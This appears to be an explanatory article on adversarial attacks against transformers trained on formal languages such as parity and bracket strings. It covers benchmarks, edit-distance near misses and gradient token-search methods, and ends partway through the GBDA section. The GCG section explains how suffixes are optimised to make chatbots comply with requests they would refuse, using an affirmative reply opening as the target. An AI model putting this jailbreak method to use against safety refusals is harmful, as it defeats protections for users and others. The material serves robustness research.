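# Adversarial robustness of transformers on formal-language tasks

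## Formal languages, transformers and adversarial inputs

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs even when someone chooses the inputs to make it fail. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace attacks on spam filters to 2004 and an effective gradient-based method against neural networks to 2013. Much of the current interest is in transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Some researchers train small transformers on formal languages, such as the set of correctly balanced bracket strings, and then search for strings that the models get wrong.

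### Languages with exact rules

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is any set of strings over the alphabet. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) gives these textbook definitions. A language in this sense is defined only by which strings belong to it, not by what they mean. Each language studied in this field also has a membership oracle, a program that decides without error whether a string belongs to the language.

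Parity is a standard example. Its alphabet is {0, 1}, and it contains every bit string with an odd number of 1s. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it, needs only two states for the job:

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
| Odd (accepting) | Odd | Even |

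On `1101`, the machine moves from Even to Odd, returns to Even, stays there on the 0, and ends in Odd, so it accepts. A language is regular if some DFA recognises it.

Flipping any one bit of a string changes its parity, which makes parity hard for a transformer to compute, though it is trivial for an automaton. Butoi and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best transformer reached 60% accuracy on parity, where guessing gives about 50%. The best LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from one symbol to the next, reached 100%.

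Balanced brackets need a stronger device, since no fixed number of states can keep count of unlimited nesting. A context-free grammar can describe them. It consists of rules for rewriting placeholder symbols, called nonterminals, until only symbols of the alphabet remain. Two rules are enough for one bracket type: S → (S)S and S → ε, where ε is the empty string. Here is a derivation of `()(())`, rewriting the leftmost S each time:

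`S ⇒ (S)S ⇒ ()S ⇒ ()(S)S ⇒ ()((S)S)S ⇒ ()(()S)S ⇒ ()(())S ⇒ ()(())`

This grammar generates Dyck-1, the Dyck language with one bracket type. Dyck-k has k types, and each closing bracket must match the type of the latest bracket still open. Capping the nesting depth makes the language regular, so a DFA can recognise Dyck-(2,3), which has two bracket types and a depth of at most three. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) recall in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that one can obtain any context-free language by intersecting a Dyck language with a regular one and then relabelling the symbols.

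A grammar with a probability attached to each rule is a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), which a program can use to sample training strings. Suppose S → (S)S has probability 0.4 and S → ε has probability 0.6. The derivation above uses the first rule three times and the second four times, so `()(())` has probability 0.4³ × 0.6⁴, or about 0.8%.

Research grammars can be much harder than this. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generate each string by starting from a root symbol, replacing every symbol in the row with the right-hand side of a randomly chosen rule, and repeating until only alphabet symbols are left. The strings are up to 729 symbols long. They are also locally ambiguous, so checking one typically requires dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and combines the results to solve longer ones.

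### A transformer on six brackets

The transformer represents each of the six tokens in the input `()(())` as a vector. Each vector starts as the sum of a symbol embedding and a position embedding, so the opening brackets at positions 1 and 3 have different initial vectors.

Attention then moves information between positions. Multiplying each vector by three learned matrices gives a query, a key and a value. The attention score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, scaled by the key length d:

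$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Position i receives the weighted average of all the values, using these weights. If six tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/6. If one score is 3 higher than the other five, its token gets a weight of 0.80 and each of the others gets 0.04. A token can gain weight only if others lose it, and several attacks in later sections depend on this.

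A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero (the ReLU function), and applies a second matrix and constant vector. The network adds the result of each step to the existing vector and passes the updated vectors to the next layer. After the last layer, an output step turns the vectors into an answer.

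All this is easier to follow with weights that do something definite. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, describe a two-layer transformer, built by hand, that recognises Dyck-1. The embedding gives an opening bracket the value +1 and a closing bracket −1. The first attention layer puts equal weight on the current position and all earlier ones, which yields the running balance of brackets divided by the position number:

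| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid string | ( | ) | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| Balance ÷ position | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Invalid string | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Balance ÷ position | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

Both strings have three opening and three closing brackets and end at balance zero. The invalid string is detectable only because its balance falls below zero at position 3. The feed-forward layer keeps the size of any negative balance and sets all other balances to zero, leaving an error of 1/3 at that position. The second attention layer averages the errors over the six positions to get 1/18. A string belongs to Dyck-1 only if this average and the final balance are both zero.

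According to Yang and colleagues, trained transformers learn to simulate the same algorithm. The algorithm has a clear weakness because a single violation in a string of n symbols can produce a signal as small as 1/n².

### Recognisers and next-token predictors

The network above is a recogniser, a model that classifies a whole string as inside or outside the language. A trained recogniser usually outputs a probability and accepts the string if that probability is at least one half. A next-token predictor instead assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. After `()(())`, for example, a good predictor assigns almost no probability to a closing bracket and divides the rest between an opening bracket and the end of the string.

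Chatbots are next-token predictors, while most theorems concern recognisers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that a predictor can easily be converted into a recogniser by having it output a verdict instead of a token at the last step. A predictor learns from valid strings alone, but training a recogniser also requires choosing invalid ones. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) avoided recognition on the ground that no general construction yields a sufficient finite set of invalid strings, and instead trained models to map one string to another.

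Butoi and colleagues object that results on such proxy tasks are not evidence about the theory, and they train recognisers directly. Half of their proposed negative examples are random strings and half are valid strings with a few random edits. They use the oracle to discard any that are valid. An attack that exposes a weakness in a recogniser does not necessarily expose one in a predictor, because a recogniser fails by misjudging whether a string is valid, while a predictor fails by producing a symbol that the rules exclude.

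### What makes an input adversarial

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a system produce erroneous outputs. They insist that the definition is incomplete without a threat model, which states the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. Nobody can test a claim of robustness without one.

An attacker's capabilities are the changes it may make to the input. In image recognition, the attacker is usually limited to small pixel changes, which are assumed to preserve the true class. That assumption fails for formal languages. Flipping one bit always changes a string's parity, and replacing one bracket in a balanced Dyck-1 string always unbalances it. The attacker can still be limited, for example to a maximum edit distance (the number of single-symbol changes) or to appending a suffix, but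 the oracle must relabel the altered string.

An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the architecture, weights and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers still mostly study white-box attacks because full access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. White-box access also supplies gradients, which methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) use to choose token swaps.

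An attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting a recogniser to accept an unbalanced string. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the intended failure.

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rest of the threat model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker may make 100 independent attempts per target, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons mix such incompatible quantities. A second problem, they add, is that the rate depends on a human or automatic judge, used in place of an ideal "oracle" that language-model researchers generally cannot consult.

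Another language model often judges whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several such judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. But the flagged responses are the ones that an attack success rate (ASR) counts as successes. Parity and Dyck-1 don't need such a judge because their correct answers can be computed exactly.

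### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Ordinary test accuracy is an average over random inputs. An attacker does not draw at random.

There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, bit strings of length 20. A parity recogniser that is wrong on exactly 100 of them has an average-case accuracy of 99.99%, and a test on 1,000 random strings will miss every error about 91% of the time. Its worst-case accuracy is zero against an attacker who may submit any string, because the attacker needs only one of the 100 errors and a computer can try every string of this length.

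Most threat models fall between these extremes: the attacker starts from a random string x and may change it a little. Worst-case accuracy is then the share of starting strings from which no permitted change leads to an error. With f for the model's verdict and L for the oracle's, it is

$$\Pr_x\big[\, f(x') = L(x') \text{ for every permitted } x' \,\big]$$

If an attacker can flip up to three bits, each failing string can be reached from 1,351 strings, counting itself. If the hundred failures are far enough apart that these sets of strings do not overlap, the attacker can cause errors on 135,100 strings, or 12.9% of the total. The recogniser's worst-case accuracy is then 87.1%, compared with 99.99% on average.

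The gap is harder to measure on longer strings, because nobody can enumerate 2³⁰⁰ cases and random testing is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. Attacks therefore need to search for failures in a directed way, though a search that finds none is only weak evidence that none exist.

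### Why researchers use artificial languages

Formal languages provide exact labels and control over the training data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete et al., 2026) uses a probabilistic automaton with two branches, one producing runs of a single letter and the other producing parity strings. Making the parity branch more likely gives the model more parity examples, but it also changes the typical length of the strings, so a simple correlation between frequency and performance is misleading. The paper's sampling method fixes exactly how often a chosen part of the automaton occurs in the data. With this control, the transformer's error on parity levelled off as examples accumulated, while an LSTM's error fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A shortage of parity data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results of 2024.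 The same experiment would be impossible on web text, where tasks overlap and have no clear boundaries.

The models can also be small enough to study in detail. Butoi and colleagues' models have five layers and about 64,000 parameters. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses a much smaller model, with one layer, one attention head and embeddings of four numbers, which made it practical to train 100 copies from different random starts. Allen-Zhu and Li needed a 12-layer network for their hardest grammar. They could still interpret it because they could compare its internal vectors with a known parsing algorithm, but no such algorithm exists for most of what a large language model does.

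Results on formal languages, however, may not carry over to natural language. Allen-Zhu and Li do not claim to cover even all context-free grammars. Butoi and colleagues leave open why transformers do so much better on natural language than on formal languages. Until that is explained, a failure on parity is poor evidence of a corresponding failure on English. Even the known benefits of training on bracket strings may have little to do with grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares bracket languages with structured data that has no formal grammar as a first stage of training, and concludes that the benefits persist at scale but do not come from a grammatical prior.

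## Making adversarial strings and checking them against the grammar

Since one edit can change a string's correct label, an attacker cannot assume, as with images, that the right answer stays the same. The test is instead whether the recogniser and the membership oracle disagree on the altered string. Take a starting string x and an edit budget k. The edit distance d(x, x′) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into x′. With f for the recogniser's verdict and L for the oracle's, x′ is an adversarial string if

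$$d(x, x') \le k \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq L(x')$$

Neither verdict on x appears in this condition. The starting string only limits where the attacker may search.

For a regular language, the DFA can serve as the oracle, and checking a string takes one table lookup per symbol. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, proposed using DFAs this way because ordinary text has no comparable oracle. They note that an earlier attack fooled a sentiment classifier by changing a single word, but the altered sentence contained grammatical errors, so its correct label was unclear.

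Testing a next-token predictor requires a slightly different oracle, one that lists the symbols allowed after a given prefix. Butoi and colleagues compute these lists in advance for every state of a DFA. A symbol is allowed if at least one valid string continues the prefix with that symbol, and the string may end at any accepting state.

### Spurious changes and missed changes

Suppose the recogniser is right about x and wrong about x′. There are only two ways this can happen:

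| True label from x to x′ | Recogniser's answer from x to x′ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Changes | Spurious change |
| Changes | Stays the same | Missed change |

If the label and the answer both change, or both stay the same, the recogniser is still right.

Two substitutions turn the balanced string `(())` into `()()`, which is also balanced. A recogniser that accepts the first string but rejects the second makes a spurious change, because its output depends on something irrelevant to the rule. One substitution turns `(())` into `(()(`, which is unbalanced. A recogniser that accepts both of these strings makes a missed change, because its output doesn't reflect something the rule depends on.

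Testing for only one of these errors can be badly misleading. A recogniser that rejects every string never makes a spurious change, because its answer never changes. Training a model to keep its answer under small edits, as one might with images, pushes it towards the same failure.

### How far apart the two classes lie

How often an edit changes the label depends on the language. The usual examples are the seven Tomita grammars, a set of regular languages over 0 and 1 that dates from 1982 and became a standard benchmark for neural networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared them by average edit distance. Let A be the accepted strings of length N and R the rejected ones, and let d(x, R) be the distance from x to the nearest string in R. Then

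$$D^N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} d(x, R) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d(x, A)\right)$$

The average edit distance of the language is the limit of this quantity as N grows. All the strings have the same length, so the calculation counts only substitutions.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | Length 8 | Length 14 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* (only 1s) | 2.51 | 4.00 | Infinite |
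| 2 | (10)* | 2.51 | 4.00 | Infinite |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.13 | 1.30 | Above 1 |
| 4 | No `000` anywhere | 1.16 | 1.22 | Above 1 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 1.17 | 1.75 | Infinite |

At length 4, Grammar 1 accepts only `1111`, which is one substitution from a rejected string. The distance from each of the 15 rejected strings to `1111` equals its number of 0s: four strings have one 0, six have two, four have three and one has four. These distances add up to 32, an average of 2.13, so D⁴ is (1 + 2.13)/2, or about 1.57. At length N, a rejected string has about N/2 0s on average, so the distance grows without limit as N increases.

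Grammar 5 accepts eight of the 16 strings of length 4. Replacing any symbol changes both counts by one. An accepted string such as `0011` therefore becomes a rejected one, and a rejected string such as `0111` becomes an accepted one, whichever position changes. Every string is one edit from the other class, and the average is exactly 1. (At odd lengths the two counts cannot both be even, so the grammar accepts nothing and the calculation uses even lengths only.)

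A random sample may miss the strings that expose a faulty recogniser. Of the 1,048,575 strings of length 20 that grammar 1 rejects, only 20 have a single 0. A recogniser that wrongly tolerated one 0 would fail on only those 20, and a test on 1,000 random rejected strings would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. Such a shortcut fails far more often on grammar 5, where a recogniser that ignores any one position is wrong on half of all even-length strings.

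The average obscures a difference between accepted and rejected strings. Under grammar 1, an accepted string of any length is one edit from rejection, and only rejected strings can be far from the border. The distance also depends on which edits are allowed. Grammar 2 rejects the string that repeats `01` fifty times. Turning it into an accepted string of the same length takes 100 substitutions, but only two edits if the attacker may delete the first 0 and add a 0 at the end.

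### The 2018 test of recurrent networks

Before anyone tried this on transformers, Wang and colleagues used DFAs to test recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They trained five kinds on short strings from the Tomita grammars and tested them on strings of 200 bits. The test has four steps:

1. Sample strings that the network and the DFA classify in the same way.
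2. Generate every string within one edit of each.
3. Discard any edited string whose true label differs from that of the original.
4. Count the attack as a success if the network changes its answer on any string that remains.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of starting strings that survive. The search is exhaustive, which is practical because at most 602 distinct strings are one edit away from a 200-bit string. Because of the third step, the test can find spurious changes but not missed ones.

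That step also limited the choice of grammars. Under grammar 1, a string of two hundred 1s has 403 neighbours, and only two of them are still accepted: one with an extra 1 and one with a 1 fewer. Grammars 2, 5 and 6 leave similarly little room around their accepted strings. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only grammars 3, 4 and 7, in 30 trials with 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings each:

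| Grammar and starting strings | Second-order RNN | Elman RNN | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, accepted | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4, accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7, accepted | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 7, rejected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

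The Elman network is the simplest of the five. The second-order network multiplies its input by its hidden state instead of adding the two, and the MI-RNN approximates this. Neither failed on any string in the test. The GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM.

On grammar 3, a single edit changed the Elman network's answer on 96% of the accepted strings that it had classified correctly, but the edit may not be the main cause. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at lengths from 100 to 200 and concluded that the network could not generalise to long strings, so its correct answers at length 200 were probably already fragile before the edit.

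They also expected a small average edit distance to make robust learning harder, but the table only weakly supports this. Grammars 3 and 4 have similar distances but quite different results, and grammar 7 produced failures in three of the five networks even though its distance is the largest of the three grammars. They suggest that grammar 7's heavily unbalanced training data led to overfitting. The test left out grammars 5 and 6, for which the prediction is strongest.

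The study also raised the possibility of extracting a DFA from a trained network and using it as a stand-in oracle when the true rules are unknown. The extraction groups the network's hidden states into clusters, treats each cluster as a state of the automaton, and records the transitions between them. The stand-in was least reliable for grammars 5 and 6, where single edits matter most. For these grammars, only the second-order network and the MI-RNN yielded a correct DFA.

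*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) later trained encoder-only transformers on the same Tomita languages and others, but to extract DFAs from the models rather than to attack them.

### Test sets made of near misses

Seven small languages give limited support for general conclusions. Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024) built *MLRegTest*, a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 symbols. They trained four architectures (a simple recurrent network, a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer) on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings per language, for a total of 21,600 models.

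The training strings had 20 to 29 symbols, and half of them belonged to the language. Each model was tested on four sets, two with strings of the same lengths as in training and two with strings of 31 to 50 symbols. In each length range, one set contained randomly drawn accepted and rejected strings. The other, labeled adversarial in the benchmark, contained pairs of strings one edit apart, with one string in the language and one outside it. For example, `0010` and `0000` differ by one edit, and only `0010` belongs to the language that forbids `000`.

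Random sampling would rarely produce these pairs, so van der Poel and colleagues constructed them by chaining together three machines: one that accepts strings outside the language, one that makes exactly one edit, and one that accepts strings inside the language. Every path through the combined machine produces a valid pair, and sampling the paths uniformly selects pairs without bias.

| Average accuracy | Short, random | Long, random | Short, one edit apart | Long, one edit apart |
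|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four architectures | 94.4% | 88.8% | 78.1% | 73.4% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Near misses lowered the models' scores by about 15 points on average, while longer strings lowered them by only about five. The transformer's score fell by about 20 points on near misses. It scored nearly as well as the GRU on short random strings but more than 15 points lower on long near misses.

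The pairs show what kind of error this is. A recogniser that gives both strings of a pair the same answer gets exactly one of them right, so a model that never detects the difference scores 50%. If a transformer with 69% accuracy never gets both strings wrong, it must classify both correctly in 38% of the pairs and miss the change in the other 62%, giving both strings the same answer. The benchmark thus measures the error that the 2018 test excluded, and it includes no pairs on which a model could make a spurious change.

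Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 strings raised the transformer's average accuracy over the four test sets only from 77.9% to 86.7%. A shortage of parameters doesn't explain its weakness either, because it had more than a million and the GRU had about 14,000. The hardest languages were those that require counting modulo some number, as parity does. One of them accepts strings over 16 letters that contain an even number of `a`s. After training on the smallest set, the GRU scored 99.96% on this language's long near misses, the transformer scored 80.92%, and the other two networks were at chance. The number of states in a language's DFA was only weakly related to accuracy.

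All the transformers used the same hyperparameters, chosen on a sample of 32 languages, so careful tuning for a single language might improve the results. But the size of the gap between the random and near-miss sets is hard to attribute to tuning, since it appeared in all four architectures.

### Near misses as training data

The models may have failed on near misses because they had hardly seen any. MLRegTest's training sets contain only random strings, whereas Butoi and colleagues put near misses into their training data by using edited negative examples. Their method, perturbation sampling, draws the number of edits K from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/2, so one edit is twice as likely as two, two are twice as likely as three, and so on. It then makes K random insertions, deletions or replacements, one after another.

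The edits can produce another string in the language, so the oracle must check every result. They can also partly undo each other, so K is only an upper limit on how far the final string is from the language.

To find the true distance from a string w to a regular language, Butoi and colleagues build an automaton that compares w with any other string, adding 0 for each matching symbol and 1 for each insertion, deletion or replacement. They combine it with the language's DFA so that only valid strings remain. The lowest total on any path through the combined automaton is the distance from w to the nearest valid string.

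They used this measure to examine a transformer's loss on 50 invalid strings for each of two languages, Dyck-(2,3) and the repetitions of `01`. The loss was highest for strings one or two edits from the language, even though training had been heavily weighted towards such strings. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a lack of similar training examples was not the only cause of the high loss.

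The method of sampling invalid strings can determine whether a network appears to have learnt a language. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks with three levels of invalid string. Strings at the lowest level, "hard 0", are random. "Hard 1" strings are within an edit distance of a quarter of the string's length from a valid string. "Hard 2" strings keep the overall structure and break only the counting rule. For example, `aabbbbccc` is a hard 2 string for the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which consists of equal runs of `a`, `b` and `c`.

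The quarter-length rule is loose, allowing up to 125 edits on a string of 500 symbols, whereas perturbation sampling is weighted towards one or two edits at any length.

The networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and faced test strings of 41 to 500. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the average accuracies over ten random starts were:

| Network | Hard 0 | Hard 1 | Hard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fully trained | 99.3% | 90.2% | 74.4% |
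| LSTM, only the output layer trained | 93.1% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Second-order RNN, fully trained | 99.3% | 97.3% | 82.1% |
| Second-order RNN, only the output layer trained | 83.3% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

In the second and fourth rows, Dave and colleagues left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the final classifier. An LSTM that had learnt nothing about counting still reached 93% against random negatives, so a high score on them is very weak evidence that a network has learnt the rule. At hard 2, full training did not improve the LSTM's average score, although its best run reached 87.5%.

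The level changed both the training and test data, so these figures do not show how one fixed model performs on increasingly hard strings. They also provide little evidence about transformers. Dave and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with embeddings of only eight numbers, but these scored close to 50% even against random negatives, so harder negatives could hardly lower their scores.

### Why a near miss is weaker than an attack

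All of these test sets depend only on the language, so their strings are near misses whichever model is tested. An attack instead searches for strings that a particular model gets wrong.

The gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy therefore remains. If a model is wrong on one of the 500 neighbours of each starting string, it will score about 99.8% on a test that samples one neighbour per string, but an attacker who tries all 500 will succeed every time. A good score on sampled near misses doesn't show that a model is robust, although a poor score can show that it is weak, as it did for the transformers in MLRegTest.

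One way to find adversarial strings is to query the model systematically. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses this approach to build an automaton that describes what a transformer has learnt. When the training data contained only valid strings, the transformers failed to learn the "garbage state", the dead end that a DFA enters once a string can no longer become valid. Their whole-sequence accuracy could still be high even though they had learnt a different language. If an extracted automaton is faithful to the model, any string on which it differs from the true DFA is an adversarial string. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed, as future work, generating attacks from extracted automata.

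Another way is to search the neighbourhood of each string directly, as in the 2018 test, but the number of strings to check grows quickly with the number of edits allowed. A 200-bit string has 200 neighbours at one substitution, 19,900 at exactly two and 1,313,400 at exactly three. Larger alphabets increase these numbers. Beyond a few edits, an attacker needs a way to choose which changes to try, and can use the model's gradients if they have white-box access.

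## Searching for adversarial tokens with gradients

An attacker's loss is a number that falls as the model gets closer to the intended failure. Its gradient measures how fast the loss would rise or fall as each number in the input changes. On an image, an attacker can use the gradient to shift thousands of pixel values slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. A string of brackets doesn't allow such slight changes, because each position holds either `(` or `)`, with no symbol in between.

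The usual way around this is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. If the four brackets of Dyck-2 are ordered `(`, `)`, `[`, `]`, the one-hot vector of `)` is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the same embedding the model would otherwise look up in a table. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication is differentiable, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026), so the attacker can compute a gradient for all four entries, including the zeros.

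Let G(i, b) be the gradient entry for token b at position i. Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so a straight-line estimate of the change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx G(i, b) - G(i, a)$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap at every position.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to choose which characters to change in news articles so that a classifier would miscategorize them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) averaged the gradient over many inputs to find short token sequences that cause the same error in any text they are added to. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) was designed to test language models' knowledge rather than to attack them. Its method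 takes the k tokens with the best estimates for one position, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that actually works best.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) extends this to all positions at once. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to find suffixes that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. Its loss is the negative log-probability of a target output y, given the whole input x including the suffix:

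$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1 \dots y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(y_h \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{h-1})$$

If a target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the target has probability 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Attacks on chatbots use an affirmative opening to the reply as the target, because a model that begins by agreeing tends to comply. When the model is a recogniser, the target is the wrong verdict.

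Each step of GCG has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. For each position, list the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Build a batch of B new suffixes, each with one swap: a random position, and a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every string in the batch and keep the one with the lowest loss.

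Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. The lists therefore hold 5,120 swaps per step, and the search tests at most 512 of them. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size of GPT-2's, testing every possible swap would take over a million forward passes per step.

AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there. With the same batch size, GCG made the chatbot Vicuna-7B produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

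To find a universal suffix, one that works on many prompts, GCG adds up the gradients and losses over those prompts. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one prompt and adding the next only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

### One step on a toy recogniser

Suppose a recogniser for Dyck-2 reads `([))` and gives it a 5% probability of being balanced. The attacker wants the recogniser to accept an unbalanced string and may replace only the last two brackets. The loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. Here are some invented gradient entries:

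| Position | Current token | `(` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `)` | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| 4 | `)` | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

With k = 2, the list for position 3 is `]` and `(`, and the list for position 4 is `(` and `]`. For `]` at position 3, the estimated change in loss is −1.1 − 0.7 = −1.8. There are only four candidates, so let the batch contain all of them:

| New string | Estimated loss | Probability of acceptance | True loss | Oracle's verdict |
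|---|---|---|---|---|
| `([])` | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Balanced |
| `([)(` | 1.80 | 0.03 | 3.51 | Unbalanced |
| `([)]` | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | Unbalanced |
| `([()` | 2.70 | 0.08 | 2.53 | Unbalanced |

The published version of GCG would keep `([])` because it has the lowest true loss. But that string is balanced, so accepting it is correct, and the attacker must add an oracle check to discard it.

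Of the other three, the gradient ranks `([)(` highest, but it makes the loss worse. The forward pass corrects the ranking and puts `([)]` first. The recogniser accepts this string with probability 0.60, although the round bracket closes while the square one is still open. A recogniser that counted brackets without matching their types would make the same mistake.

The forward pass can correct the ranking only among the strings it tests. With k = 1, the only candidate at position 4 would be `(`, so the search would never test `([)]`, a failure one swap away. Once the check had discarded `([])`, the search would move to `([)(`, because GCG keeps the best string in the batch even when it is worse than the current one.

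The estimate is wrong because the loss doesn't change linearly between tokens. For example, if we blend the two one-hot vectors at position 4, with weight t on `(` and 1 − t on `)`, the loss might be 3.00 − 1.2t + 1.71t². The slope at t = 0 is −1.2, so a straight line predicts a loss of 1.80 at t = 1. The actual loss falls to 2.79 at t ≈ 0.35, then rises to 3.51 at t = 1.

### How reliable the estimate is

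In real models, the gradient's ranking of token swaps is often wrong. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared this ranking with the true one and found that the gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. An attack is therefore much more likely to find the best swap if it tests the top ten candidates instead of using only the first.

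Cardoso and colleagues applied GCG to a different task, finding inputs that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient-ranked candidate list, so a high rank made a swap hardly more likely to help, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. The final activations also varied between repeated runs from the same starting prompt, typically by a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. They conclude that GCG easily gets stuck in local minima, where no single swap it tries helps.

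*GlitchMiner* (2024) explains, as the toy example did, that a straight-line estimate is most accurate close to the current token, and that AutoPrompt and GCG make up for its errors by testing large batches. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) shows that this tolerance for error can save computing time. It skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal vectors. The prediction need not be exact, since the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

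### Optimising blends of tokens

Another approach accepts blends during the search and converts them into tokens at the end. The attack known as GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), stores a score for every token at every position and adjusts the scores by ordinary gradient descent. It turns the scores into a blend with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

$$P_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\theta_{i,u} + g_{i,u})/\tau\big)}$$

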